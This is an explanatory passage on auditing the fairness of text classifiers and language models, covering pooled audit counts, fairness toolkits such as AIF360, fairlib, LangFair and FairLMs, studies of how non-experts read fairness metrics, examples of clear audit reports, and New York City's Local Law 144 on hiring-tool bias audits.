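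Auditors who pool their results should add up the counts rather than average their separate gaps. Suppose one auditor finds that a model flagged 5 of 10 texts about group A and 19 of 190 about group B, a gap of 40 points. Another finds that it flagged 19 of 190 texts about group A and 1 of 10 about group B, a gap of zero. The average gap is 20 points, but the combined rates are 12 and 10 percent, so the gap across all 400 texts is only 2 points. Averaging gives the first auditor's 10 texts about group A as much weight as the second auditor's 190.

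The researchers divided comments from the Civil Comments dataset among 20 simulated auditors and measured how often a model flagged comments about each group. The middle 90 percent of the auditors' estimates of the gap spanned 14 points when their mixtures of comments were similar, and 181 of a possible 200 points when the mixtures were very different. In the second case, many auditors found a gap in the wrong direction. Adding up the counts gives the exact gap for all the texts together, but it can hide opposite gaps at different organisations, as pooling did for drivers and accountants. Organisations with enough texts should therefore publish their own results too.

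When auditors share only their counts, cheating is easy because nobody can check the texts behind them. In a simulation with 20 honest auditors and a true gap of about 23 points, two dishonest auditors could make the model look fair by inventing their counts. The researchers' system, AUDITOPUS, limits how many queries each auditor can report in a round. It also compares each auditor's new counts with its earlier ones and gives less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent. An honest auditor's results stay fairly steady because it keeps sampling from the same texts, while a dishonest auditor has to keep adjusting its figures to cancel out everyone else's.

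In tests on two datasets, AUDITOPUS never let a moderately or very unfair model pass, even when 49 percent of the auditors were dishonest. It was less reliable for models close to the limit, where a small false shift could change the verdict. It also assumes that dishonest auditors work with the model's owner but not with one another, but an owner who recruited several could easily coordinate their reports.

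## What existing toolkits measure and leave out

Many auditors download a toolkit instead of programming their own calculations. A toolkit is a package of ready-made fairness metrics, often with methods for reducing the gaps it finds. Ojewale and colleagues cite a survey of 152 audit practitioners in which 62 percent used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360, but only 7 percent followed a standard framework for the whole audit. Toolkits differ mainly in what the user has to supply, which limits what they can check.

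### From comments to a table of numbers

IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), Fairlearn (started at Microsoft) and Aequitas (from the University of Chicago) are general-purpose toolkits. They work on a table with one row per person or text and columns for the correct answer, the system's decision and the group. The calculation is the same whether the decisions came from a text classifier or a credit-scoring formula.

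To use one of these toolkits on a forum's filter, the auditor runs the filter on labelled comments, applies the forum's threshold and assigns each comment to a group. The auditor then gives the toolkit the last three columns of a table like this invented example.

| Comment (the toolkit doesn't receive this) | Group | Correct label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a gay man." | LGBT | Harmless | Removed |
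| "Another gay bar has closed in town." | LGBT | Harmless | Kept |
| A gay man greets a friend with a reclaimed slur | LGBT | Toxic | Removed |
| "My gay Muslim neighbour bakes for the whole street." | LGBT | Harmless | Removed |

The toolkit counts one toxic comment correctly removed and two of three harmless comments wrongly removed, a false positive rate of 67 percent. Given thousands of rows, it would calculate these figures for every group in seconds, along with the gaps and ratios between them.

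It cannot detect that the third label is probably wrong. If the auditor relabels that comment as harmless, the false positive rate rises to 75 percent, because removing the comment now counts as a mistake. The fourth comment mentions two groups but appears under only one, so its removal won't affect any figure for Muslims unless the auditor adds a column for religion. The table also doesn't show what the wrongly removed comments have in common, which the developers need to know to repair the filter.

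These toolkits lose even more information when an auditor tests swapped texts. Suppose an auditor changes the group named in 100 comments. In 20 pairs the filter removes only the version about group A, and in another 20 only the version about group B. The swap changed the outcome in 40 percent of the pairs, but the toolkit will find equal removal rates and report no gap unless the auditor also links the two versions of each comment. An auditor who uses these toolkits should keep the texts, number the rows and read a sample of the mistakes.

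### Toolkits that work on texts and models

*fairlib* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a toolkit that both trains text classifiers and measures their fairness. The user supplies texts, correct labels and the group for each text. All of its fairness metrics are calculated from true and false positives and negatives, so it measures much the same things as the general-purpose toolkits. But because it also trains the classifier, it can apply 14 methods of reducing gaps between groups and compare the results.

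Usually no single method gives both the best accuracy and the best fairness score, so fairlib offers rules for choosing a model. One rule picks the model closest to an ideal point that combines the highest accuracy and the highest fairness achievable on the dataset. If these are 0.80 and 0.98, a model with accuracy 0.79 and fairness 0.90 is √(0.01² + 0.08²), or 0.081, from that point. A model with accuracy 0.73 and fairness 0.97 is √(0.07² + 0.01²), or 0.071, away. The rule picks the second model, which is six points less accurate but seven points fairer, because the formula gives the two scores equal weight. A user who disagrees with that weighting can set a minimum for one score and maximise the other, which makes the choice explicit.

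Other toolkits examine language models. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) presents a package with 13 benchmark datasets and three families of metrics, based on a model's internal vectors, its word probabilities, and the text it generates. The user supplies the model and often lists of words. One metric compares the probabilities of "he" and "she" in the gap in "___ is an engineer", after adjusting for how likely each word is when the sentence doesn't name the job.

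The package calculates a score for any words the user enters. One example in the paper uses a single first name for each of three groups: "John", "Mamadouk" and "Liu". The example only illustrates the code, but someone who copied it for an audit would be measuring three names rather than three groups.

The benchmarks also vary in quality. Blodgett and colleagues criticised four of the 13 (CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet, WinoBias and WinoGender) in 2021. FairLangProc loads these four in the same way as the others, and Pérez-Peralta and colleagues refer readers to a separate survey for a description of the datasets.

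*LangFair* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025), a package built at the American healthcare company CVS Health, is meant to assess a language model for one particular use. The user supplies typical prompts from that use, and the package collects the model's responses and calculates metrics for toxicity, stereotypes and differences between responses to counterfactual versions of the same prompt. It includes a guide to choosing among the metrics. This is closer to what an employer or hospital needs than a general benchmark, though the results still depend on how well the prompts match real ones.

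The sample code in *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024), LangFair's companion paper, requests 25 responses to each prompt because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Few auditors could read the 12,500 responses that 500 prompts would produce, so LangFair uses other models to score them. A scoring model that mistakes a dialect for rudeness would distort the results. The illustrative sample output includes a "Cooccurrence Bias" of about 0.45, and the user has to decide whether that is high.

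### Checking the test before running it

*FairLMs* (Zhang, Larionov and colleagues, 2026) is a newer library meant to catch some of these problems. It combines 33 metrics and 14 methods of reducing bias with 14 diagnostics, which examine the test data and the scorer instead of the model.

FairLMs records what each metric needs, such as word probabilities, or correct labels and groups, and compares this with the chosen model before running a test. For example, the original CrowS-Pairs score requires the probabilities of hidden words, so an auditor using it on a chatbot that returns only text should get an error message before paying for any queries. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier toolkit, FairPy, had this kind of mismatch. FairPy's developers reported that some metrics failed because they need the probability of a whole word, and many models split words into pieces.

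Every result also includes the settings, the library version and a "hash", a short code that changes if the test data changes. If two auditors get different scores, they can check whether they ran the same test. But the hash covers only the test data, so it wouldn't reveal that a supplier had changed the model without changing its name.

The diagnostics can assess a benchmark before anyone runs it on a model. They check how well it represents different groups, whether stereotypes have leaked into it, whether its construction introduced bias, and how the scorer behaves. Some results depend on a reference that the auditor chooses. If 4 percent of a benchmark's items concern Muslims, that share is right when the reference is a country where 4 percent of people are Muslim, but only a third of what it should be when the reference is a forum where 12 percent of comments concern Muslims.

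FairLMs can show that a model provides the vectors needed for WEAT, the word-association test, but not that WEAT predicts whom the model would recommend for a job. Zhang and colleagues checked many of their metrics against published results and got the same values. This is good evidence that the code is correct, but the published metrics may still measure the wrong thing. The paper doesn't report a trial with working auditors.

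| Toolkit | What the user supplies | What it computes | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIF360, Fairlearn, Aequitas | Correct labels, decisions and groups | Selection and error rates by group, with gaps and ratios | Whether the labels and groups are right, or anything about the wording |
| fairlib | Texts, correct labels and groups | Similar rates, before and after attempts to reduce gaps | Whether the labels and groups are right |
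| FairLangProc | A model, with word lists or a benchmark | Bias in vectors, word probabilities and generated text | Whether the words or benchmark suit the model's use |
| LangFair | Prompts from the intended use and access to a model | Toxicity, stereotypes and counterfactual differences in responses | Whether its scorers are biased |
| FairLMs | A model or its outputs, test data and audit settings | 33 metrics, and 14 diagnostics of test data and scorers | Whether a metric matters for the intended use |

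### A tool built to a profession's standards

General-purpose toolkits leave the choice of metric to the user, but a profession with established standards can build them into its software. ETS, the American organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL tests, did this for automated scoring. In *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring*, Madnani, Loukina and colleagues (2017) note that specialists in educational measurement had already researched fair assessment extensively. They argue that the best way to get developers to follow the specialists' recommendations is to provide free tools that produce the necessary analyses.

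ETS's RSMTool helps developers build and evaluate programs that mark essays. According to its documentation, a single command runs a standard set of analyses and puts the results in a report, and users can remove analyses or add their own.

The standard set of measures is useful because any one of them can miss a serious problem. Suppose people give three students from one group marks of 2, 3 and 4, and the program gives them 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The correlation between the two sets of marks is perfect, even though the program marks every student half a point lower. A developer can detect this by also comparing the average marks from people and from the program for each group.

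### How professionals get on with the toolkits

In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng and others asked practitioners to think aloud while working with AIF360 and Fairlearn. Eleven people finished the exercise, and the researchers used an online survey to see whether the findings applied more widely. *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) summarises this study and two similar ones. In these studies, the toolkits helped people learn about fairness and build fairer models, but gave them too little help in designing a suitable evaluation. Participants often inappropriately redefined their task to fit the tool. With text, this could easily happen when three annotators disagree about a comment but the toolkit's table has room for only one label.

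People who evaluate language models have further difficulties. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 of them, half at big technology companies. Before the interviews, they listed seven properties that measurement tools should ideally have. They asked about datasets, benchmarks and metrics as well as software.

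| Property | What it means | Effect on the interviewees' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | It measures what people think it measures | All 12 considered it, usually first |
| Specificity | It suits the particular system and use | All 12 considered it, usually first |
| Interpretability | People can understand the result | Some considered it later |
| Actionability | People can act on the result | Some considered it later |
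| Reliability | Similar uses give similar results | Seldom decisive |
| Scalability | It can handle a growing workload | Seldom decisive, except in live monitoring |
| Extensibility | Users can adapt it to other systems | Nobody reported considering it |

Five of the 12 interviewees had found no public test or tool they could use, and no test or tool was used by more than two of them. One interviewee had looked at a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many of the texts merely contained words about gender. The same person complained that with these tools "you end up with a number" and then have to decide when it becomes a problem. Six interviewees were uncomfortable using public benchmarks because a model's developers might have trained it on the questions.

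Useful tools could go unused because some employers' rules about security or data licences prohibited them, or because some staff didn't have time to look for a suitable tool and made their own. One company preferred to test its software with a short list of cases that must never fail, but an interviewee there didn't know how to reduce a large benchmark to "the 30 cases that should not fail if we change anything".

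The lack of interest in reliability is worrying because rewording a prompt can change a result considerably. Harvey and colleagues suggest that the tools had usually failed on validity or specificity before anyone checked their reliability. They recommend that designers publish the range of scores their tools give on known datasets, explain how a score of 0.3 differs in meaning from 0.8, and build tools from separate parts that users can replace.

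These interviews can't show how common each problem is. The researchers sent unsolicited emails to 73 people and got one interview, so they recruited most participants in other ways, and people who had struggled may have been more willing to talk. The interviewers also asked directly about their seven properties, which is probably why the interviewees didn't add an eighth.

*From Expectation to Habit* (Voria, Lambiase and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of toolkit adoption, surveyed 181 people in the software industry. It asked how useful and easy to use they found fairness toolkits, whether their employers supported them, and how often they used one. Expected usefulness was the strongest predictor of intending to use a toolkit, with a coefficient of 0.465, followed by habit at 0.323. The first coefficient means that a rise of one standard deviation in expected usefulness went with a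 rise of 0.465 standard deviations in intention, other things being equal. Habit was the strongest predictor of actual use. Ease of use and organisational support had no clear effect.

The result for habit is close to circular, because people who use a toolkit often are likely to describe using it as a habit. Voria and colleagues also gave priority to people who already knew fairness toolkits well, who may have overcome the obstacles that stopped others. The survey therefore doesn't show that employers can neglect training and time. Its more useful finding is that people want to know whether a toolkit will do what they need, which matches what Harvey and colleagues heard about validity.

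### Most tools cover the middle of an audit

Ojewale and colleagues collected 390 audit tools between August 2022 and September 2023. They counted checklists, statements of principle and databases as tools, as well as software. They also interviewed 35 people at 24 organisations who carry out audits or build audit tools. They grouped the tools by seven stages of an audit.

| Stage | Tools | Examples |
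|---|---|---|
| Discovering harms | 43 | Databases of incidents, ways for the public to report problems |
| Setting and managing standards | 184 | Statements of principle, checklists |
| Getting access from the developer | 12 | Controlled access to models or data |
| Collecting data independently | 42 | Software for copying web pages, data donated by users |
| Analysing performance | 116 | Fairlearn, AIF360 |
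| Communicating results | 2 | Charts of a dataset |
| Pressing for change | 13 | Spaces for organising, legal search |

The counts add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve several stages. A summary table in the same paper gives slightly higher figures for most stages. In both sets of figures, tools for standards and performance outnumber those for discovering harms, communicating results and pressing for change by about five to one. Only 27 of the performance tools measure fairness, and two support qualitative analysis, such as reading what a system produced.

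The number of tools is an imperfect guide to what auditors lack. The standards category includes 75 statements of principle, largely because many organisations write their own. A second incident database might be less useful than one good one, and pressing for change may depend more on lawyers and campaigners than on software. Ojewale and colleagues also searched mainly in English and found mostly Western tools.

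The interviews still support the main finding. Auditors said they needed to hear from the people affected but found few tools for reaching them. They also spent much of their time preparing data. One government auditor said making sense of tables and columns was "90%" of the job. The researchers found no audit tool designed for this work, and no public register where auditors could publish their reports.

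Some auditors distrusted the performance tools they had. One auditor at a start-up wasn't convinced that some of the methods were valid, and several wanted tools whose workings others could inspect. Yet 30 percent of the performance tools were proprietary, compared with 22 percent of all the tools.

### What a fairness certificate would have to cover

A certificate for language systems would also have to cover much that toolkits don't measure. For *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (2024), Freiberger and Buchmann interviewed 14 experts about what an auditor should examine before certifying a system as fair, and grouped the answers into six criteria with 18 subdivisions. The right-hand column below is an assessment of how much a toolkit could help with each.

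| Criterion | What an auditor might check | How a toolkit could help |
|---|---|---|
| Process | What fairness means for this use, and how risk affects the scope of the audit | Very little |
| Governance | Who is responsible for fairness, how staff are trained, what the company publishes | It can record settings and results |
| Project planning | Whom the system affects, and whether it suits its purpose | Very little |
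| Data | Where texts came from, whom they represent, how annotators labelled them | It can count groups and measure agreement |
| Modelling and evaluation | Choice of metrics, deliberate attempts to cause failures, tests with affected people | It can do most of the calculations |
| Operations | Tests after updates, ways for users to report unfair outputs | It can repeat the same tests |

All 14 experts mentioned assessing the data and evaluating the model, and nine wanted clear responsibility for fairness within the company. Only three asked whether the developer had set fairness targets at the planning stage, and one suggested involving affected people in the evaluation.

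How often the experts mentioned a criterion is a doubtful guide to its importance, although Freiberger and Buchmann suggest that the criteria mentioned most often tend to be the most important. The interviewers were short of time and skipped topics that an expert didn't feel qualified to discuss. Twelve of the 14 experts worked on language technology in the private sector, so they know how companies build these systems but are more likely to face an audit than to be harmed by such a system. People rejected by a screening program might have ranked their own involvement higher.

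The criteria are best used as a list of questions, since they have no pass marks and Freiberger and Buchmann didn't design or test a certificate. An auditor could still use them to show a client how much work remains after the toolkit has produced its figures.

### Do toolkits encourage box-ticking?

Balayn and colleagues tested whether toolkits change how people think about harm. They interviewed 30 people who develop or evaluate machine-learning models and gave them a model to build. Eleven had already used Fairlearn and nine AIF360. People new to toolkits did one task before a tutorial on Fairlearn or AIF360 and another after it, so the researchers could compare how they approached each.

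The toolkits made people more aware of fairness metrics and more likely to use them. They had no effect on whether people considered wider questions of harm, such as whether anyone should build the system at all. They also encouraged a "checkbox culture" among some participants, who applied the metrics without thinking about their limits. A company could equalise error rates across groups for a program meant to detect dishonesty from job applicants' writing, without asking whether writing reveals dishonesty.

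The study had no comparison group that spent the same time discussing harms without a toolkit, and a short tutorial may not reflect months of use. But Hollanek reaches a similar conclusion in *The Ethico-Politics of Design Toolkits*, which reviews earlier surveys of ethics toolkits. He argues that most toolkits rest on a reductionist idea of ethics, which limits the change they can bring about.

The case for toolkits is mostly practical. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues point out that researchers never released the code for many published methods, so without a shared package few people could use them. Ojewale and colleagues interviewed an auditor at a large technology company who defended tools with built-in frameworks. The auditor agreed that a checklist "is not the right answer" but said many organisations don't know where to start.

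That is a good reason to give beginners a common minimum, and Balayn and colleagues' own results suggest that toolkits get people to measure gaps they might otherwise ignore. But an organisation may treat the minimum as a pass mark. Auditors can reduce this risk by writing down the harm, the groups and the acceptable gap before they open the toolkit, and by listing in the report what they didn't check.

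Better software would solve only part of the problem. Balayn and colleagues found that how people used toolkits depended on their training, their personal background and especially their organisation's incentives. A developer whose manager wants only a figure for the records has little reason to read the wrongly removed comments, even with a better toolkit.

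## How people without statistical training read the results

A manager who receives a fairness figure has to decide whether to keep using the system. On the example forum, the filter removes 15 percent of harmless comments about group A and 5 percent of those about group B.

| Reader | Decision | What they need from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Keep, change or switch off the filter | Which error to fix, and what a fix might make worse |
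| Lawyer | Whether the result supports a claim of discrimination | Whom the auditor compared, and how certain the gap is |
| Regulator | Whether to investigate or penalise the company | Whether the gap breaks a rule, and how to repeat the test |
| Journalist | Whether to publish, and under what headline | How many people lose comments, and an example |
| Someone who writes about A | Whether to appeal, complain or leave | How often harmless comments like theirs disappear |

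Few of these readers will know what a false positive rate is, and a short explanation may not be enough.

### Do people understand the metrics?

*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people could apply fairness metrics rewritten as rules for decisions such as hiring. In the first study, 147 people read a demographic parity rule, under which women's share of job offers must equal their share of applicants. They answered nine questions, such as whether the rule always lets a manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants (it doesn't). The average score was 6.2.

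In the second study, each of 349 people read one of four rules: demographic parity, equalised odds, equal false positive rates or equal false negative rates. After the researchers dropped questions that didn't measure understanding consistently, the average score was 53 percent. Seven of the nine original questions had only two possible answers, so that score may not be much better than guessing.

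People seemed to find the rule about false negatives hardest. It requires an employer to turn down equal shares of qualified men and qualified women, and several participants couldn't see why an employer would turn down qualified people at all. Those given this rule scored 11 points lower than those given demographic parity, after adjusting for education. But only four questions worked for this rule, compared with seven for demographic parity, so the two groups' scores were based partly on different questions.

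People with a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than those who hadn't finished high school. In the second study, participants' confidence had no relationship with their scores. In the first study, 57 people said they had relied at least partly on their own idea of fairness instead of the rule, and they averaged under 5 out of 9, compared with 7.1 for those who used only the rule. A manager who reads that a filter "satisfies equal opportunity" could easily substitute their own idea of fairness for the term's definition.

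People who understood a rule were more likely to object to it. The relationship was very weak in the second study (a correlation of 0.11), but an auditor shouldn't assume that readers who raise no objection have understood the result.

### Experts can be swayed too

Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, asked 24 machine learning practitioners, not lay readers, to choose one of three toxicity classifiers for a social media platform. Fourteen of the participants had work experience or education in AI fairness. Model A was an ordinary classifier. The researchers had trained Model B to give the same answer when someone swapped an identity term, and Model C to be similarly accurate for comments about different groups. Participants chose again after each new set of results.

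| What participants had just seen | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| Accuracy for comments about particular groups | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Four sentences with swapped identity terms | 7 | 16 | 1 |
| Ten further tests that they chose themselves | 9 | 11 | 4 |

Models B and C were almost equally fair. Swapping identity terms left the decision unchanged for 74 percent of comments with B and 72 percent with C, compared with 50 percent for A. The average accuracy gaps for minority groups were 4.5 points for B and 4.6 for C. Yet participants preferred C by 12 to 2 after one set of results and B by 16 to 1 after the next. Everyone saw the results in the same order, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their content from the effect of their order.

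All ten people who stayed with Model A after seeing the group results said they did so because it caught toxic comments. Among comments containing words such as "black" or "african american", the model caught 94 percent of the toxic ones but also flagged about 40 percent of the harmless ones. Some of the ten may have knowingly accepted those wrong flags. But if the metric shown can sway people who build such systems, it will probably sway lay readers at least as much, since they may not know that other metrics exist.

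### How presentation changes the verdict

Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, had people choose between two investment models. In one example, the fair model returned 50 percent to everyone, while the biased model returned 40 percent to men and 80 percent to women, which gave it a higher average. The 1,326 participants in the first experiment chose the fair model 49.8 percent of the time when they read the returns as text, but 34.8 percent when they saw bar charts.

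The apparent advantage of text did not reappear in a second experiment, which used 410 people, eight wordings and four chart designs. Participants chose the fair model slightly more often with charts (42.7 percent) than with text (41.0 percent). The researchers call this difference significant, but they tested it on thousands of resamples of the same 410 people, which makes it look more certain than it is. An auditor can reasonably use either format.

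Labels had a clearer effect. People were less likely to choose a model that the researchers had labelled as biased, even when it was the fairer one. The word "fair" at the top of a report could mislead readers just as much, even if the figures below it show bias.

Self-interest mattered too. Among people investing for themselves, 26 percent of women and 17 percent of men chose the fair model when the alternative favoured their own gender. When the alternative was biased against their gender, 69 percent of women and 50 percent of men chose the fair model. A manager whose own comments are never removed may likewise find a 10-point gap easy to tolerate.

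In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 818 people charts explaining how a model had decided on loan applications. About three quarters were beginners in machine learning or knew nothing about it. People understood much more when a chart stated how strongly, and in which direction, each factor had affected the decision than when they had to work it out (average scores of 39 and 23). How well people thought they understood was only weakly correlated with their scores (0.33).

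People who understood a biased model better tended to trust it less, mainly because they noticed the bias. But changing only the chart could also make people see less bias and trust the model slightly more. A company could do the same to make a poor audit result look harmless. The charts explained individual decisions, so these findings are only indirect evidence about how people read audit reports.

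The best explanation may also depend on the problem. In *Explaining Models*, an experiment with more than 160 crowd workers, Dodge, Liao and Zhang (2019) found that some styles of explanation may be better at exposing a fault throughout a model, and others at exposing unfair treatment in a particular case. An audit report can cover both by giving rates for each group and an example of a mistake.

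### What lay people choose for themselves

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024), in *EARN Fairness*, explained eight fairness metrics to 18 people without AI training and let them choose which they preferred, using a credit-rating model as the example. Nobody put demographic parity first, although it is a standard choice for auditors. Seven people preferred conditional statistical parity, which here meant comparing applicants with similar jobs, savings or credit histories. Others preferred counterfactual fairness, which requires the same decision if only the applicant's age, gender or status as a foreign worker changes.

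The participants then formed three teams, and each team had to agree on a metric. One voted, one reached a deadlock before compromising, and one held a debate that a few members dominated. All three chose a combination of conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. The first team would compare similar applicants across groups, then use the counterfactual test if someone complained. A forum could similarly compare removal rates for comments on the same topic, then swap the identity term in any comment whose writer appeals.

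These compromises are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. The researchers had asked for unanimous decisions, and the easiest way to reach one is to include everyone's preferred standard. The teams also didn't have to build a model that met both standards.

In a later study, *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025), 26 people chose which characteristics to check, which metric to use for each, and how much unfairness to allow. Again, nobody chose demographic parity, and 20 people used different metrics for different characteristics. Participants also worried about characteristics that discrimination law doesn't cover. For example, 15 wanted to check whether the model treated people differently for not giving a telephone number.

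Participants set average limits of 3 to 6 percent for the metrics they chose most often, whereas practitioners often accept a 10 percent difference. The percentages don't mean the same thing for every metric, and participants gave up nothing by setting strict limits. Still, a company shouldn't assume that the people it affects would accept its limit. Involving them also takes time, because a researcher guided each session and nine participants said the metrics took considerable effort to understand.

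### What makes a result usable

*Metrics for What, Metrics for Whom* (Delobelle, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) defines actionability as the degree to which a measure's results let people take informed action. The practitioner who complained to Harvey and colleagues about ending up with a number was missing this. Delobelle and colleagues listed what a measure's creators should state and checked 146 papers that proposed bias measures for language technology.

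| What the creators should state | Papers that did | Example for the forum |
|---|---|---|
| Why anyone needs the measure | 80% | Users say harmless comments about A disappear |
| What counts as bias | 75% | Removing harmless comments about one group more often |
| The range of possible results | 82% | −100 to 100 points |
| The ideal result | 77% | Zero |
| The intended use | 53% | This filter, at its current threshold |
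| How reliable the measure is | 19% or 40% | The gap is probably between 7 and 13 points |

The last row has two figures because the paper's text counts 28 papers that discussed reliability, but its table adds up to 59. Of the papers that gave an ideal result, only about a third discussed it. A reader of the others would know that zero is best but not whether 10 is a serious problem.

Tests of Amazon's experimental résumé screener, which the company began developing in 2014, produced a more useful result. They showed that the screener ranked women lower and penalised résumés containing the word "women's", so the developers could try to correct its treatment of particular words. Amazon later stopped using it to rank candidates and kept a much simpler version for tasks such as removing duplicate profiles. But the company hadn't published the results, so applicants couldn't withdraw and regulators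 couldn't intervene.

Delobelle and colleagues didn't test whether papers that meet their standards lead to better decisions, and they acknowledge that a measure could meet every standard and still not be useful.

### Common misreadings

A manager may take a passing result as proof of fairness. The forum's impact ratio of 0.82 passes the four-fifths rule, but the filter still removes harmless comments about A three times as often as harmless comments about B.

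"Three times as often" can also mislead readers if a journalist prints it without the counts. The phrase would be equally true of a filter that removed three of 20 harmless comments about A and one of 20 about B. Changing just two of that filter's decisions could erase the gap.

The company's lawyer could point out that the filter catches 80 percent of toxic comments about each group, and conclude that it treats the groups equally. The lawyer would be treating equality on one metric as equality on all of them, and ignoring that the filter flags harmless comments about some groups more often than others.

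Readers may also assume that a group missing from the results is unharmed. If a sample used to audit a comment filter contains only nine comments about disabled people, the auditor may leave that group out of the table, and a regulator may then assume that the filter does not harm them. The auditor should name the group in the report and say that the sample was too small to tell whether the filter harms them.

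The filter removes 15 percent of harmless comments about A, and 120 of the 280 comments it removes, or 43 percent, are harmless. Readers can also easily mistake the first percentage for the second. A moderator deciding whether to trust a flag needs the 43 percent figure. The 15 percent figure is the chance that a writer's harmless comment about A will be removed.

### A poor report and a better one

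Here is a poor report on the forum's filter:

> The classifier satisfies equal opportunity (the true positive rate is 0.80 for both groups) and passes the four-fifths rule with an impact ratio of 0.82. The false positive rate differs somewhat between the groups (0.15 vs 0.05, p < 0.001). Overall, the system is fair.

A better one might read:

> The filter removes harmless comments about group A three times as often as harmless comments about group B. In random samples from March, it removed 120 of 800 harmless comments about A (15 in every 100) and 45 of 900 about B (5 in every 100). Members of both groups judged which comments were harmless. Allowing for chance, the true gap is probably between 7 and 13 in every 100. One removed comment said only that the writer belonged to A and had just moved to town. The filter misses 20 in every 100 toxic comments about either group. There were too few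 comments about disabled people to test. The results apply only to the filter's current version and threshold. The forum had agreed to act on any gap above 5 in every 100, so a moderator should check flagged comments about A before removal until the developers have repaired the filter and a new test confirms the repair.

A better report begins with the harm and avoids an overall verdict, because Gaba and colleagues found that a label could influence people more than the evidence did. It states the size and direction of the gap, which helped readers of Kaufman and colleagues' charts. It also describes the fairness rule instead of calling it "equal opportunity", since many of Saha and colleagues' participants applied their own idea of fairness instead of the rule they were given. It reports both types of error because Ashktorab and colleagues' practitioners changed their minds depending on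 which results they had just seen.

The evidence that people understand "15 in every 100" better than "15%" is mixed. Gaba and colleagues cite earlier research that found they do, but participants in their own experiment made similar choices whatever the wording. The evidence for including the example of a removed comment is also limited. One of the practitioners found swapped sentences easier to judge than scores because each answer was either "toxic" or "non-toxic". A vivid example can make a rare mistake seem common, so it should appear beside the counts. The details about the threshold, the judges and the agreed limit follow Delobelle and colleagues' recommendations, which are based on argument rather than experiments with readers.

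An auditor can test a draft report by asking a few intended readers how many harmless comments the filter removes and what they would do about it. Asking whether they understood the report is less useful, because readers' confidence was only weakly related to their understanding in these studies.

### Audits led by users

People who use a system can also help decide what an audit looks for. Stanford HAI's *AI Audit Challenge 2023 Finalists* includes the developers' descriptions of several tools for this purpose. With IndieLabel, a user labels a few comments by their own judgement. The software compares these labels with those in the classifier's training data and predicts how the user would label thousands of other comments. It then shows the topics where the user and the classifier seem to disagree most, and helps the user write a report.

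Non-technical users tried IndieLabel on a popular toxicity classifier. They found problems that formal audits had already identified, and two that earlier audits had underreported: the classifier missed veiled hate that perpetuates stigma, and it flagged slurs that marginalised groups had reclaimed. Larger audits by Hartmann and colleagues and by Chance and Chang later found similar problems in other moderation systems, which supports the users' findings. IndieLabel's predicted labels may still be inaccurate for someone whose views are rare in the training data.

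Crowd-Audit collects many users' reports on Perspective and condenses them into one report for an expert. Ceteris Paribus searches for discriminatory output from a language model on a topic the user chooses. The user marks interesting examples and crosses out irrelevant ones, and the tool looks for more like the interesting ones. Like red teaming, this search can't show how common the failures are.

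Experts can use Meerkat, a programming library, to build simple interfaces for people who don't write code. It can handle long texts, but its developers' three demonstrations all involved images or computer vision, and their summary mentions no faults found by non-technical users. Meerkat is therefore weaker evidence than IndieLabel for user-led audits of text.

The main objection to all these tools is that volunteers aren't representative. People with free time, strong opinions or a recent grievance are more likely to take part, and an organised group could flood an audit with complaints. Even if 30 of 40 reports concern group A, A may not suffer three quarters of the harm.

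Volunteers' reports are a poor basis for calculating rates, but they can show auditors what to test. Suppose ten users complain that a forum's filter deletes comments containing a reclaimed slur. An auditor can draw a random sample of comments containing the word, ask members of the group it refers to which uses are harmless, and measure how many of those the filter removes.

Expert auditors aren't representative either. In Ashktorab and colleagues' study, some practitioners drew on personal experience when choosing what to test, and others struggled to think of any sentences. Groups from which nobody volunteers are a harder problem, because auditors may mistake their silence for satisfaction. An auditor who hears nothing from disabled users, for example, should ask some of them directly.

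## From an audit result to accountability

The forum in the sample report had agreed to act on any gap above 5 in every 100, but nobody could force it to keep that promise. For an audit to hold anyone accountable, several things have to go right:

1. The rules cover the system that causes the harm.
2. The auditor is independent and can get the evidence.
3. The people affected can find the results.
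4. Somebody has a duty to respond to a bad result.
5. A regulator checks that all this happens.
6. People harmed by the system can get a remedy.

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. There have been problems at nearly every step from audit to accountability.

### What New York City requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) allows an employer to use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

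Under the city's rules, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio for a tool that selects applicants. For a tool that only scores them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor does this for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups and all 14 combinations, which makes 23 ratios. The law doesn't require any test for age or disability.

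Scoring rates can hide a serious gap between groups. Suppose 50 people from group A and 50 from group B apply, and 25 from each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top ten, and all ten are from group B, group A gets no interviews.

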